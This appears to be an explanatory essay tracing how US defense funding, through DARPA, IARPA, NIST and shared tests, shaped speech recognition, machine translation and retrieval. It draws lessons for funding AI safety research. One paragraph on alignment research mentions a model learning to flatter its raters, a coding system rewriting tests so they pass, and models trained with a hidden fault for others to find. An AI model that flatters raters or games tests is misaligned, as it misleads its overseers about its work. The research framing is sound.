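# How defense funding shaped language technology, and what that implies for steering AI safety research

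## How defense agencies fund and test language research

Since the 1950s, United States defense and intelligence agencies have paid for much of the research that lets computers transcribe speech, translate text and search documents in foreign languages. The agencies needed these tools because they collect far more foreign speech and writing than their linguists can process. Funding the research also let officials decide whether researchers worked on Russian, Arabic or Somali, whether they worked on newspaper articles or telephone calls, and how well a system had to perform to count as a success. Governments have now begun to fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence, and the history of language technology is relevant to judging how far such funding can move a field toward the problems a government cares about.

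The two agencies that matter most in that record are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, in some periods ARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). DARPA is the research agency of the Department of Defense. President Eisenhower created it in 1958, after the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. IARPA has done the same job for the intelligence agencies since 2007, on a smaller scale. Bonvillian's 2018 study, *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones*, counted roughly 100 program managers at DARPA and 25 at IARPA. Both agencies contract the research out to companies and universities, which they call performers.

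Most American academics know a different kind of funder, the National Science Foundation (NSF), where the idea for a project normally comes from the applicant. Outside experts judge the proposal on the two criteria listed in NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and NSF staff consider their advice before deciding. A 2025 memo to NSF staff, *Updates to Merit Review Processes*, reduced the experts' role by cutting the minimum number of reviews from three to two and letting staff recommend some awards without a panel discussion.

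At DARPA and IARPA, a program manager conceives the program, sets its milestones and picks the contractors without formal peer review. Managers typically leave after less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. Before a program is funded, the manager has to answer eight questions that DARPA's *Research* page calls the Heilmeier Catechism, after a director of the 1970s. They include what the work will cost, how long it will take, and which tests will show success midway and at the end.

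### One program from idea to hand-over

IARPA's MATERIAL program (Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language) is a good example of the sequence. *Corpora for Cross-Language Information Retrieval in Six Less-Resourced Languages* (Zavorin, Bills et al., 2020) dates the idea to 2015. The aim was to help analysts who read only English find information in Somali or Pashto documents. IARPA managers pitch such ideas to their director and deputy director, who can approve them quickly.

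In August 2016 IARPA published *Proposers’ Day Notification for Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information* (2016), which invited possible bidders to a one-day meeting. It described an "English-in, English-out" system: an analyst would type a query such as "zika virus" and add a domain such as health or government, and the system would return relevant foreign-language documents with short English summaries. The meeting also let bidders look for partners, since few groups could cover speech, translation, search and summarization alone. IARPA told bidders they would not need to know the languages. Once the work was under way, program manager Carl Rubino wrote in *IARPA’s Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages* that the program barred teams from buying in language expertise, to push them toward machine learning.

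The formal solicitation came out on January 19, 2017, with proposals due on March 20. IARPA's *MATERIAL* page names four lead contractors: Johns Hopkins University, Columbia University, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, and Raytheon BBN Technologies, a research company owned by a defense contractor. They began the 47-month program in October 2017.

All the teams worked on the same assignment. Bonvillian, drawing on IARPA's director at the time, describes many of the agency's programs as tournaments and reports that about a quarter of its budget goes to independent testing. Managers talk to each team every two weeks, read a report from it every month and meet with it every quarter. Senior staff and outside reviewers reconsider the funding every six months, and at least one team typically loses its place in each phase. At most research agencies, by contrast,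 a manager's main work ends with choosing whom to fund.

MATERIAL's teams first practiced on Swahili and Tagalog. In September 2018 IARPA revealed that the "surprise language" on which it would grade them was Somali. For each language, the teams received training data consisting of 800,000 words of news text with English translations, and telephone conversations with transcripts, which Zavorin and colleagues put at between 77 and 180 hours depending on the language. The testers also collected about 15,000 documents per language and withheld most of them, so teams could not read these or adjust their systems to them.

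The score penalized a system for missing relevant documents and for false alarms. English-speaking crowd workers then read the summaries and decided which documents fit the query, so a team's summaries could raise its score by helping the judges throw out false alarms, or lower it by leading them to reject relevant documents. A program manager can also redefine the problem partway through. After the first phase, IARPA dropped the domains to simplify the queries and the analysis, so the program no longer distinguished between Zika as a health matter and Zika as a government matter, a distinction that was prominent in the 2016 invitation.

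It is harder for an outsider to establish what happened at the end, because intelligence agencies rarely disclose which tools they use. IARPA involves its customers, the intelligence agencies, in the pitch and the reviews, and usually draws up a hand-over plan with them in the second or third year. By its director's count in 2017, 70 percent of programs past their midpoint had handed at least one technology to an intelligence agency. For MATERIAL, IARPA (2021) announced that the teams had exceeded expectations, but its example of reuse is a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins, where researchers adapted the methods to Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Rubino said there that the approach "should soon be a standard and reliable tool for our analysts", which suggests that it was not one yet. The program page does list one product in government operation, a set of crawlers that gather text, audio and video.

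### The tester and the data supplier

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, designs and runs the tests for these programs. It has had a group for this since the 1980s. NIST's *Past Projects* lists assignments ranging from reading handwritten Arabic to live spoken translation between American soldiers and local civilians. Because NIST does not compete for the contracts, rival teams can accept its scores. It also runs open versions of some tests for researchers outside the program. NIST's *IARPA Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language (MATERIAL)* names two for that program, one for speech recognition and one for search across languages. Researchers call the combination of shared data, a fixed score and a neutral scorer the common task method.

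The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) at the University of Pennsylvania has produced the data for many programs. ARPA official Charles Wayne asked for bids to host such a body, and the linguist Mark Liberman wrote the winning bid. The consortium opened in 1992. Language Industry Monitor's *ARPA’s Deep Pockets* (1993) reported that ARPA funded it for two years and expected it to support itself afterwards through membership and license fees.

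LDC began by distributing data and later produced it as well. For one DARPA program on informal language, according to LDC's *Past Projects*, its staff collected forum posts, text messages and chats in English, Chinese and Egyptian Arabic, translated and annotated them, and corrected the output of translation systems so that NIST could score it. The data remain in use after the contracts end, and ETHW's *Mark Yoffe Liberman*, a profile on an engineering history site, credits LDC with distributing more than 120,000 copies of some 2,000 databases, in 91 languages, to over 3,600 organizations. Many people who never held a defense contract have therefore worked on languages that a defense official picked.

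### Four tasks, and why each language needs its own data

Suppose a Somali radio station reports a flood. *Speech recognition* turns the broadcast into written Somali. *Machine translation* turns the Somali text into English. *Information extraction* picks out people, places and organizations, their relations and the events they take part in, and stores these in a fixed form, such as "flood; Beledweyne; Tuesday". *Information retrieval* finds the report among thousands when someone searches for floods. MATERIAL's teams had to chain several of these together. If the speech recognizer garbles a town's name, a search for that town may miss the report, however good the search engine is. But the steps don't all matter equally, and Zavorin and colleagues warn that high scores for transcription or translation alone do not guarantee good retrieval.

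Modern systems learn these tasks from examples. A speech recognizer uses transcribed recordings to learn which sounds match which written words and which words tend to follow one another. A translation system learns from sentences paired with their translations. English recordings don't supply Pashto words, so someone has to collect data for each language. *LORELEI*, DARPA's outline of a program it was preparing in 2014, says that existing methods take multiple years and tens of millions of dollars per language, mostly for translating and transcribing. At that price, and with more than 7,000 languages in the world, officials who choose which data collection to fund in effect decide which language will get working technology next.

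The choice of languages depends on scientific and practical concerns as well as intelligence needs. Babel, the IARPA speech program that came before MATERIAL, covered 26 languages. Rubino reports that its manager, Mary Harper, considered how much the languages differed in sound, grammar and script, the number of native speakers, the quality of the phone lines, the supply of transcribers, and whether the region was stable enough to record in safely. She also preferred languages that nobody on the competing teams spoke.

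Some learning does carry over between languages. Babel's teams got better results by training on several languages together, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the new data needed for the next language. Even a system that needs no Pashto training data needs Pashto test data, because the tester must have correct answers to compare with the system's output.

### Word error rate

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate. A tester lines up the machine's transcript with a careful human one, in the way that gives the fewest errors, and counts three kinds: substitutions (*S*), where the machine wrote a wrong word; deletions (*D*), where it left a word out; and insertions (*I*), where it added one. The total is then divided by *N*, the number of words the speaker actually said:

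**WER = (S + D + I) / N**

Say the speaker said "the convoy leaves the village at noon" and the machine wrote "the convoy leaves village at new moon".

| Spoken | Transcript | Error |
|---|---|---|
| the | the | |
| convoy | convoy | |
| leaves | leaves | |
| the | (nothing) | deletion |
| village | village | |
| at | at | |
| noon | new | substitution |
| (nothing) | moon | insertion |

That makes three errors for seven spoken words, a rate of 3/7, or about 43 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the machine inserts enough extra words. It also weights every word equally, so the missing "the" counts as much as the wrong "new", though only the garbled "noon" would send someone to the road at the wrong time.

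Whether 43 percent is bad depends on what the transcript is for. In Babel's last period, IARPA required a rate of 50 percent or less, which this transcript would have met. The program aimed to find keywords in large amounts of recorded speech, and the transcript got both "convoy" and "village" right. A long conversation with that many errors would be unpleasant to read. Translation needs other scores because a sentence has many correct translations. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and HTER measures how much a person has to edit the output to correct it.

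### What a funder can change

Alignment research, which governments have more recently begun to fund, is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Some researchers work on training. A model that is rewarded whenever human raters like its answers may learn to flatter the raters, so researchers look for ways of rewarding it that avoid this. Others test how models behave. A researcher may give a coding system a program that fails its tests and watch whether the system repairs the program or rewrites the tests. Or one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and a second team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it.

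A funder can affect a research field in several distinct ways. It can make the field larger, as ARPA and NSF would mostly have done in 1993 when they offered up to $2 million a year for three years for many kinds of language research. It can also change which problems researchers choose, as IARPA did when it paid four strong teams to spend a year on Swahili, Tagalog and Somali. And it can change the standard of success. IARPA scored MATERIAL's teams on whether an English speaker ended up with the right documents, which gave them a reason to fix whatever was harming the search results, even when the fix didn't improve the word error rate.

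*Steering* here means deliberately changing which problems a field works on or solves. Growth alone doesn't count, since a field can double in size and keep its old interests. A new standard of success can steer a field as effectively as a new topic, because researchers under contract work on what raises their scores. In practice, funding steers a field and grows it at the same time. For example, the money that buys Somali recordings also pays graduate students, some of whom will later work on something else.

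Judging whether the funding made a difference also requires the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without it. A program can hit every target and still have changed little if a company was about to build the same thing for its own customers. Commercial interest is a rough guide. Bonvillian notes that IARPA's language work concentrates on languages of little commercial interest, and it is hard to see who else would have paid for that work. The case is much less certain for English dictation, which many firms had reason to want. Timing matters too, because bringing a technology forward by ten years is worth much more than bringing it forward by one. So does the work that performers gave up to take the contract. The question for each period since 1954 is therefore which abilities, in which languages, were developed because these agencies paid for them, which would have arrived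 anyway, and how much later.

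## 1954 to 1985: Russian translation, the first speech program and the loss of funding

The first American money for machine translation went to Russian because the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the enemy, and officials in Washington knew worryingly little about the country. The Defense Department took an interest early. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* describes a June 1952 meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) attended by nearly everyone working on the idea. Duncan Harkin of the Defense Department told them that his department, and probably other agencies, would pay for projects.

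Leon Dostert attended the meeting as a skeptic. He had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war, had worked for the forerunner of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and now ran an institute at Georgetown University that trained linguists for government service. He left convinced that a small working experiment would help the field more than further theory, and he persuaded Thomas Watson of IBM, an old friend, to collaborate on one.

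### The 1954 demonstration

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings and six rules of grammar. According to IBM's press release, it translated more than sixty sentences. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", with a few for the general reader, such as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning".

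The rules worked through number codes attached to the dictionary entries. The Russian preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of", and its entry carried the code 141. Whenever the computer read a 141, it looked back for a word coded 241 or 242. It printed "about" if it found 241 and "of" if it found 242. *Nauka* (science) carried 242, so *nauka o* came out as "science of". Another rule reversed the order of two words, which turned *gyeneral mayor* into "major general". Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin had chosen the sentences themselves, so the program only had to handle constructions they had planned for.

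The newspapers reported how small the vocabulary was, but Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, wrote on the front page of the *New York Times* that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Dostert called the event a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flight, and predicted that computers might translate important kinds of text in several languages within five years, perhaps three. He thought a hundred rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

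The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) gives the best accounting of the government funding that followed, listing grants by year. NSF gave MIT $18,700 in October 1954. Georgetown got its first $100,000 in 1956, formally from NSF, though the CIA supplied $65,000 of it. The Air Force spent $400,000 in 1956 and $1.5 million in 1959. By 1965 total government funding had reached $19.8 million. Two thirds came from the Defense Department and the CIA, and the Air Force alone paid almost half.

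### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the director of NSF, acting for all three funders, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, known as ALPAC, was chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Its members decided at the outset that agencies could justify this research either as good science relevant to their mission or as a way to get cheaper or better translation soon. They concluded that most of the money had been spent for the second reason, so they studied translation as a whole, including the human translators the machines were supposed to relieve.

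The 1966 ALPAC report found no shortage of translators. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. In a sample of physics abstracts, 76 percent of the papers were in English and 14 percent were in Russian. A scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less.

The Air Force was already using machine translation at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, where an IBM system translated about 100,000 Russian words a day and human editors corrected the output. This cost $36 per 1,000 words, slightly less than the division's own translators but more than outside contractors, who charged $33. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and science editors generally ranked its translations higher. Machine-translated documents took an average of 109 days, mostly because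 of editing, page assembly and queues between the steps.

The committee also cited a test in which the American Institutes for Research gave readers the same Russian documents in human translation, edited machine translation and raw machine output. The figures below show how much worse readers did with the machine versions than with the human translation.

| Text | Less accurate | Slower | Lower comprehension |
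|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Physics, raw | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% | 21% | 25% |

Unedited output was mostly decipherable but tiring to read. The report prints four systems' translations of the same article on space biology. The system descended from Georgetown's translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets", and two others printed both possible meanings of a plant's name, "onion/bow". The committee remarked that the 1954 sentences had been more readable. After eight years of work, Georgetown's project had needed human editors to produce anything useful, and the edited translations took longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. The committee concluded that no computer had yet produced a useful translation of ordinary scientific writing without human help, and that none was likely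 to do so soon.

The evidence on cost and quality is strong, but the finding that nobody needed more translation is less secure. The committee treated it as decisive that no intelligence organization was asking for more money for human translators, but that reflects demand at the prices and delays of 1965. It knew that requests under one free translation scheme ran to five times what the scheme could supply, but dismissed them because the demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That is a fair point about waste, but a poor guide to what people would do with translations that cost almost nothing and arrived in seconds. The committee had also heard, in support of its finding, that intelligence analysts had no time to read more than they already got.

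ALPAC still recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science that should not be judged by its use in practical translation. It also called for work on faster human translation, ways of measuring quality, and machine aids. A West German military agency, for example, gave its translators a computer-made glossary for each document. Translators without one took 66 percent longer on average.

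Before publication, some people feared that the report, read in isolation, would end support for computational linguistics too. At their request, Pierce added an estimate that NSF could usefully spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics at four or five centers. The three agencies had spent an average of about $2 million a year on translation research and related subjects. Pierce was therefore proposing to spend more and to shift the field from translation toward the study of language.

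Funders made cuts more readily than new investments. Sparck Jones (1994), in *Natural Language Processing*, judges that the report "almost killed" translation research and led to cuts, especially in the United States, despite its recommendations for linguistics. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, could name only a few American institutions that still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

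A researcher's post on the blog Earning My Turns (2008) argues that the committee backed detailed theories of grammar and missed the approach that eventually worked, which was to learn translations from statistics over large amounts of text. That approach drew on communication theory, which Pierce and his colleagues knew well. The criticism is fair in principle, but probably no one could have acted on it in 1966, even with more funding, because computers were too slow and had too little storage. Sparck Jones notes that analyzing a single long sentence could take seven minutes on the best machines of the day, and programmers went to great lengths to save storage.

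### Pierce's letter and the speech program

Pierce turned to speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, "Whither Speech Recognition?". In the abstract, reproduced in slides from IEEE (2021), the engineers' association, he observes that funds had been available and that "results have been less glamorous". Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarizes his argument that a general speech recognizer would need about as much intelligence and knowledge of English as a native speaker. On a noisy train, a native speaker can follow an English conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because the native speaker constantly guesses at what the noise covers.

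Pierce also criticized the researchers' methods. He complained that they spent a great deal of time and money building elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, when they should have run experiments that produced clear and sure knowledge. Bell Laboratories stopped its own work on speech recognition. *Spoken Language Communication with Machines* (Pieraccini and Lubensky, 2005) puts the gap at almost a decade. Furui puts it at only a few years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT resumed the work.

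In 1971 DARPA began a five-year, $15 million program called Speech Understanding Research. Bill Woods, who led the work at the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), described its origins at a meeting recorded in Science Applications Inc's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). DARPA had asked a group of experts whether they could build a system in three years that understood any number of speakers, in real time and in noise, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They said no, but thought there was a good chance of success with five years and easier conditions. The vocabulary was cut to 1,000 words, the speakers would use a good microphone and avoid strong regional accents, and the system could restrict them to an artificial grammar. The target was to misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences. This "semantic error" differs from the word error rate, since a system could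 get a small word wrong and still answer the right question.

The word "understanding" in the program's name came from a view of speech close to Pierce's. Woods described experiments in which people tried to identify sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. They were wrong about 25 percent of the time, even though they could name several possibilities. But they identified 96 percent of the words when a computer looked up those that fit their partial descriptions and they could use grammar and meaning to choose among the matches. The researchers reasoned that context might help a machine in the same way.

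Four systems reached the final evaluation in 1976: one from BBN, one from System Development Corporation, and two from Carnegie Mellon University, Hearsay-II and Harpy. All except Harpy used hand-written rules to try to get from sounds to words to meaning. Harpy's designers instead laid out every sentence the task allowed, with its variations in pronunciation, as paths through a network of 15,000 points. The program compared the incoming sound with these paths and dropped poor matches as it went, so it did not have to search the whole network. Harpy understood 95 percent of the test sentences and won. Sparck Jones calls it, with some regret, the least theoretically interesting of the speech systems.

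Pieraccini and Lubensky nonetheless write that no system met the program's requirements, because Harpy needed four minutes to process a three-second sentence. It ran on a machine that executed 0.4 million instructions per second, so the sentence took roughly 100 million instructions. The planners had set the speed goal, a few times real time, for a future machine that would execute 100 million instructions per second. Harpy would have finished the sentence in about a second on such a machine, so it met the goals as written, although nobody in 1976 could have put it to practical use. The teams had also tested on different tasks with different grammars, which made it hard to say how much better Harpy's method was than the others.

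Histories of the program, including Mark Liberman's, disagree about how long it ran and why it ended. Some say it ended in 1975 because DARPA was frustrated with the results. The minutes of a November 1975 meeting suggest instead that it was ending on schedule, at a time when money was short. The program manager, Major David Carlstrom, opened the meeting by referring to the time "when the ARPA program terminates in another year". He said that money was very strained, and that DARPA wanted to keep the technology moving but would probably find it hard to pay as much as before. He hoped to learn what the other agencies in the room would spend. The program therefore ran its planned five years. No one had scored the final systems at the time of the meeting, so a disappointing result cannot explain the decision to end the program, though the lack of anything usable may have made a successor harder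 to defend.

### How complete the gap was

Some American funding for machine translation continued after ALPAC, so Liberman's claim that it fell to zero for more than 20 years is not literally true. Hutchins (1996) points out that research did not stop at once and that Wayne State University, for example, continued its work. The Air Force never stopped translating Russian by machine. In 1970 it replaced its IBM system with Systran, a program by Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, and it kept using Systran for decades. The English was awkward but good enough for analysts who wanted to know roughly what a Soviet paper contained.

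Other governments did not accept ALPAC's verdict as final either. The European Commission, which had to publish in several official languages, acquired Systran in 1976. Soon afterwards Canada, which has two official languages, began translating its weather forecasts from English to French with a system built specifically for them. Both had a steady need for translation at home, which ALPAC had not found in the United States. Liberman's statement is much more accurate if it refers to broad American programs of open research. Systran gave the Air Force a translation service, but it did not replace the dozen or so university groups that the agencies had once paid to try different approaches.

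The agencies clearly influenced how much work was done on translation, but twelve years of funding did not produce the accurate, readable translation they wanted. Defense money made Russian translation a field, and little of that field remained after the money was withdrawn. There was little commercial interest to replace it. J.C.R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin, by then at the electronics company Bunker-Ramo, both told ALPAC that they would not advise their companies to offer machine translation.

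IBM also funded speech recognition, setting up its own group in the 1970s. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that only four of its early members knew anything about speech. The group treated recognition as a problem of probability and had the computer learn from recordings what rival groups were writing as rules. This work drew partly on defense research, since some of the mathematics came from Leonard Baum at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and James Baker, who joined the group later, had built a statistical recognizer at Carnegie Mellon during the DARPA program. But IBM paid for the work for its own reasons and continued it after 1976. Researchers at Bell Laboratories, where Pierce had once ended work on speech recognition, helped spread the method in the early 1980s. It was already becoming the standard approach when Charles Wayne restarted DARPA's speech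 funding in the mid-1980s.

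## 1985 to 1998: Funding returns on condition of shared tests

Wayne was on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He wanted money for a field whose reputation still suffered from Pierce's charge of glamour without knowledge. He had the groups that DARPA funded attempt the same task, on recordings or texts they had not seen, and had a neutral party score the results. Nobody could then impress a sponsor with sentences picked in advance, as Dostert had in 1954. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, calls the idea "glamour-and-deceit-proof". A talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) more bluntly describes the method's origin as an attempt to guard against fraud.

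*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) argues that no program without shared tests could have won funding in America at the time. But at least one large contractor had its money well before there was a test. *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989) reported to DARPA on a contract that BBN had held since April 30, 1985, and DARPA's researchers did not discuss plans for common tests until the fall of 1986. Wayne may have promised tests when he asked for the funds, but the tests are probably a better explanation for why the funding lasted than for why it started.

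Two engineers turned the idea into a working procedure. David Pallett ran the testing at NIST, which was still the National Bureau of Standards when he began. George Doddington, of the research institute SRI International, chaired the committee that negotiated the speech tests of the early 1990s. By 1994, he was presenting the progress of DARPA's whole language program at its workshop (Weinstein, 1994).

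### The common task method, step by step

The participants first had to agree on a task. In *CSR Corpus Development*, Doddington names twelve committee members, from universities, NIST and companies including IBM and AT&T, who met ten times within a few months, mostly by telephone, to design a test of dictation. People who dictate say "comma" and "period" aloud. Some members wanted this in the recordings, but others thought it would make the reading unnatural, so half the recordings include spoken punctuation.

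A dispute about training data was harder to resolve. Some members wanted no limits, because finding more data is a legitimate way to improve a system. Others wanted every group to use the same data, so that a better score would mean a better method. In early 1992 the committee gave up on a single rule and recommended several options. *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*, by Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues, describes the compromise of the following year. Every group had to take a central test, the "hub", using training data and word statistics that the committee specified. Groups could also submit results obtained with any data they chose. Optional "spoke" tests covered specific problems, such as background noise or an unfamiliar microphone.

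Pallett reports in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that the first tests in March 1987 had no agreed scoring program, and that BBN, Carnegie Mellon and Texas Instruments each supplied their own. The definition of a word also varied. BBN's system printed "San Diego" as two words where the official transcript had one, so the scorer could count an error even though the system had recognized the name correctly. Pallett's group combined the best features of the programs into a new one and distributed it so that any research group could calculate its own score at any time.

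Pallett also published the scoring program's faults. It aligned two transcripts by finding the alignment with the lowest total penalty, and it penalized a deletion plus an insertion more than one substitution. It therefore counted hardly any deletions in a very bad transcript. A researcher named Hunt simulated a recognizer that dropped 26.9 percent of the words, and the method counted only 0.16 percent as deletions. By his figures, the method gave a word error rate of about 154 percent when the true rate was 181 percent. For a good recognizer, the discrepancy was negligible.

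Groups trained their systems on one part of the data and adjusted them on a second, and NIST kept a third for the test. Eight of the twelve speakers in the June 1988 test also appeared in recordings that groups might have used for training, so several researchers met before the test and defined a standard training set of 72 other speakers.

NIST released the test recordings when a test began. The groups ran their systems on their own computers and sent in the output, so the procedure still depended on some trust. Pallett conceded that the early selections of test sentences were not properly random. His group had typically taken the first 25 sentences on a speaker's tape, and people tend to read more carefully at the start of a session, so the scores from those tests may be slightly too high.

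A group that disagreed with its score could appeal. In the dictation tests of late 1993, six groups challenged the official transcripts of 151 sentences, and NIST changed 83 of the transcripts. Many of the changes allowed a second spelling. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues published every group's results side by side in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*. The groups then met at a workshop and explained how their systems worked, so the losers could adopt the winner's method before the next round. Kubala and colleagues credit the tests with spreading new techniques quickly among speech researchers worldwide.

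Mark Liberman recalls that disgruntled researchers compared the shared tests to being back in first grade, where someone tells you exactly what to do and then tests you over and over. He replied that researchers were soon testing themselves constantly. They had the scoring program and the development data on their own machines, so they could check an idea the same day instead of waiting for the official test. Sparck Jones (2001) had a more basic reservation in *Automatic language and information processing*, that such laboratory tests made very strong assumptions. Complaints about test-driven research grew in later years.

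### From ship queries to the Wall Street Journal

The first series used a collection called Resource Management, in which people read aloud queries and commands that a naval officer might give a database of ships. The vocabulary was 991 words. Under the best conditions of October 1987, systems got about 96 percent of the words right, with a word error rate of roughly 6.5 percent. Much of that accuracy came from a grammar that ruled out most word sequences. As a sort of worst case without the grammar, Pallett cites a system that got 20 percent of the words right and inserted 75 extra words for every hundred spoken.

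BBN and Carnegie Mellon also let visitors speak to their systems live. The systems took about ten times as long to answer as the visitor took to say the sentence. In 1976, Harpy had taken eighty times as long, though on a much slower computer.

DARPA kept this test stable for years, so a falling error rate meant that the systems had improved. Doddington credits Resource Management and TIMIT, a more basic collection of recordings, with the first serious advances in recognizing speakers who were not in a system's training data. But he calls Resource Management's limitations "painfully obvious". The language was artificial, the speakers were reading, and a system could score well without understanding anything.

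For the successor, DARPA's researchers chose dictation of financial news from the *Wall Street Journal*, partly because they already had access to 50 million words of its text. Recording people reading articles aloud was also cheap, since the article served as the transcript. Janet Baker of Dragon Systems led the design. Her company, which she had founded with James Baker from the earlier IBM group, made dictation software and also received research funding from DARPA. English dictation would probably have been developed without defense money, but companies had less reason to produce a large set of recordings that their competitors could also use.

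In the main test of November 1993, ten people read a total of 200 sentences. The eleven systems had word error rates of 11.7 to 19.0 percent. Three speakers caused unusually many errors, and all three spoke at 165 words a minute or more, compared with 145 or less for the others. Pallett and colleagues acknowledged that a larger test would have been more informative, since many of the differences between systems were too small to be statistically significant.

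The optional tests show how narrow the achievement was. BBN's system had an error rate of 14.2 percent in the main test. The table gives its results under harder conditions, first with the adjustments for each condition switched off and then with them on.

| Condition | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists dictating in their own words | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Non-native speakers, after 40 practice sentences each | 32.0% | 14.5% |
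| Speech through a telephone handset | 29.3% | 12.5% |

The last two tests used a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which should have made them easier than the main test. An agency that wanted to transcribe intercepted calls would have cared much more about the results of those two tests than about the main result, and the calls would rarely have been in English.

LIMSI, a French government laboratory that was not a DARPA contractor, had the lowest error rate in the main test. A group at Cambridge University, also a volunteer, was statistically tied with it. Groups from Canada and Germany also took part. DARPA had thus drawn foreign laboratories to its problem for little more than the cost of the data and the tests. The result weakens the case that DARPA's contracts were essential, because the best system came from outside them, although LIMSI did train on DARPA's recordings.

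American companies also took part without funding. In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, Wayne lists ten groups funded for spoken language work in 1991 and thanks AT&T for participating voluntarily.

### Air travel queries and Navy messages

DARPA wanted systems that could act on spoken requests, so between 1990 and 1994 it also ran tests on the Air Travel Information System (ATIS). People planned trips by asking questions in their own words, and the system had to return the right flights or fares from a database. To collect realistic questions before such systems worked, researchers had a hidden person interpret what people said.

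The scoring rule for ATIS is an unusually clear example of how a funder can change what researchers build. Until 1992, a wrong answer counted as two errors and a refusal to answer counted as one. A system with a probability *p* of being right had an expected penalty of 2(1 − *p*) if it answered and a penalty of 1 if it refused, so it should answer only when *p* was above one half. In 1993 DARPA's program manager decided that a wrong answer and a refusal would each count as one error. The expected penalty for answering fell to 1 − *p*, which is never worse than refusing. Pallett and colleagues report that most developers appeared to change their strategies and that systems now made little use of "No Answer". A traveler would probably have preferred the old rule, since a wrong departure time can do more harm than no answer.

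The lowest error rate for spoken questions that made sense on their own fell from 10.2 percent in 1992 to 8.9 percent in 1993. For questions that depended on earlier ones, such as a request for the cheapest of the flights just listed, it rose from 12.5 to 17.5 percent, though the 1993 set was apparently harder. Volunteers generally did worse than contractors on ATIS, unlike in the dictation test. Pallett and colleagues suggest the volunteers may have put in less effort.

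For written language, the main series was the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which the Naval Ocean Systems Center set up with DARPA's support. The task was information extraction, in which systems filled in a template for each event that a message reported. An exploratory round took place in 1987. The 1989 test used Navy operational reports, and the 1991 test used news from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the government office that monitored foreign media. More rounds followed in 1992, 1993 and 1995, and the last was in 1998. Researchers had to enter a system in the test to attend, so even those without funding worked on the assigned task.

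DARPA also returned to machine translation in 1991, 25 years after the ALPAC report. Wayne wrote that developing ways to evaluate machine translation would be an important part of the first phase.

### TREC and the attempt to put a price on it

In 1990 or 1991 Wayne asked Donna Harman of NIST to build a large collection of documents for TIPSTER, a DARPA program on searching and analyzing text. Harman suggested opening the data to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results. The workshop became the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which first met in 1992 with 25 groups.

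Researchers in information retrieval had shared test collections since the 1960s, so TREC mostly added scale. The largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, and the first TREC used about 750,000. Nobody could read that many for each query and mark the relevant ones. NIST's *Shared data and community evaluations* explains that the participants' own results helped identify which documents needed labeling. Laboratories that entered the competition therefore also helped build the collection that others would later test on.

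Search improved over the period. According to NIST, participants doubled the number of useful documents a given search returned. SMART, a long-running research system, improved by an average of 20 to 25 percent a year in the mid-1990s in its developers' tests on the original 1992 collection.

NIST later commissioned a study of whether TREC had been worth the money. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) compared the years from 1991 to 2009 with a hypothetical history without TREC. The team surveyed retrieval researchers and used the answers of the 93 based in the United States, of whom 28 worked at companies and 61 at universities. The central question was open-ended, and respondents put their own dollar value on what TREC had given them.

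The answers added up to $105 million in benefits, or $153 million when extrapolated to organizations that had not replied. Running TREC had cost $29 million, and American participants had spent about $1 million more to use it. After the usual government discounting of later years, each dollar spent had returned between $3.35 and $5.07.

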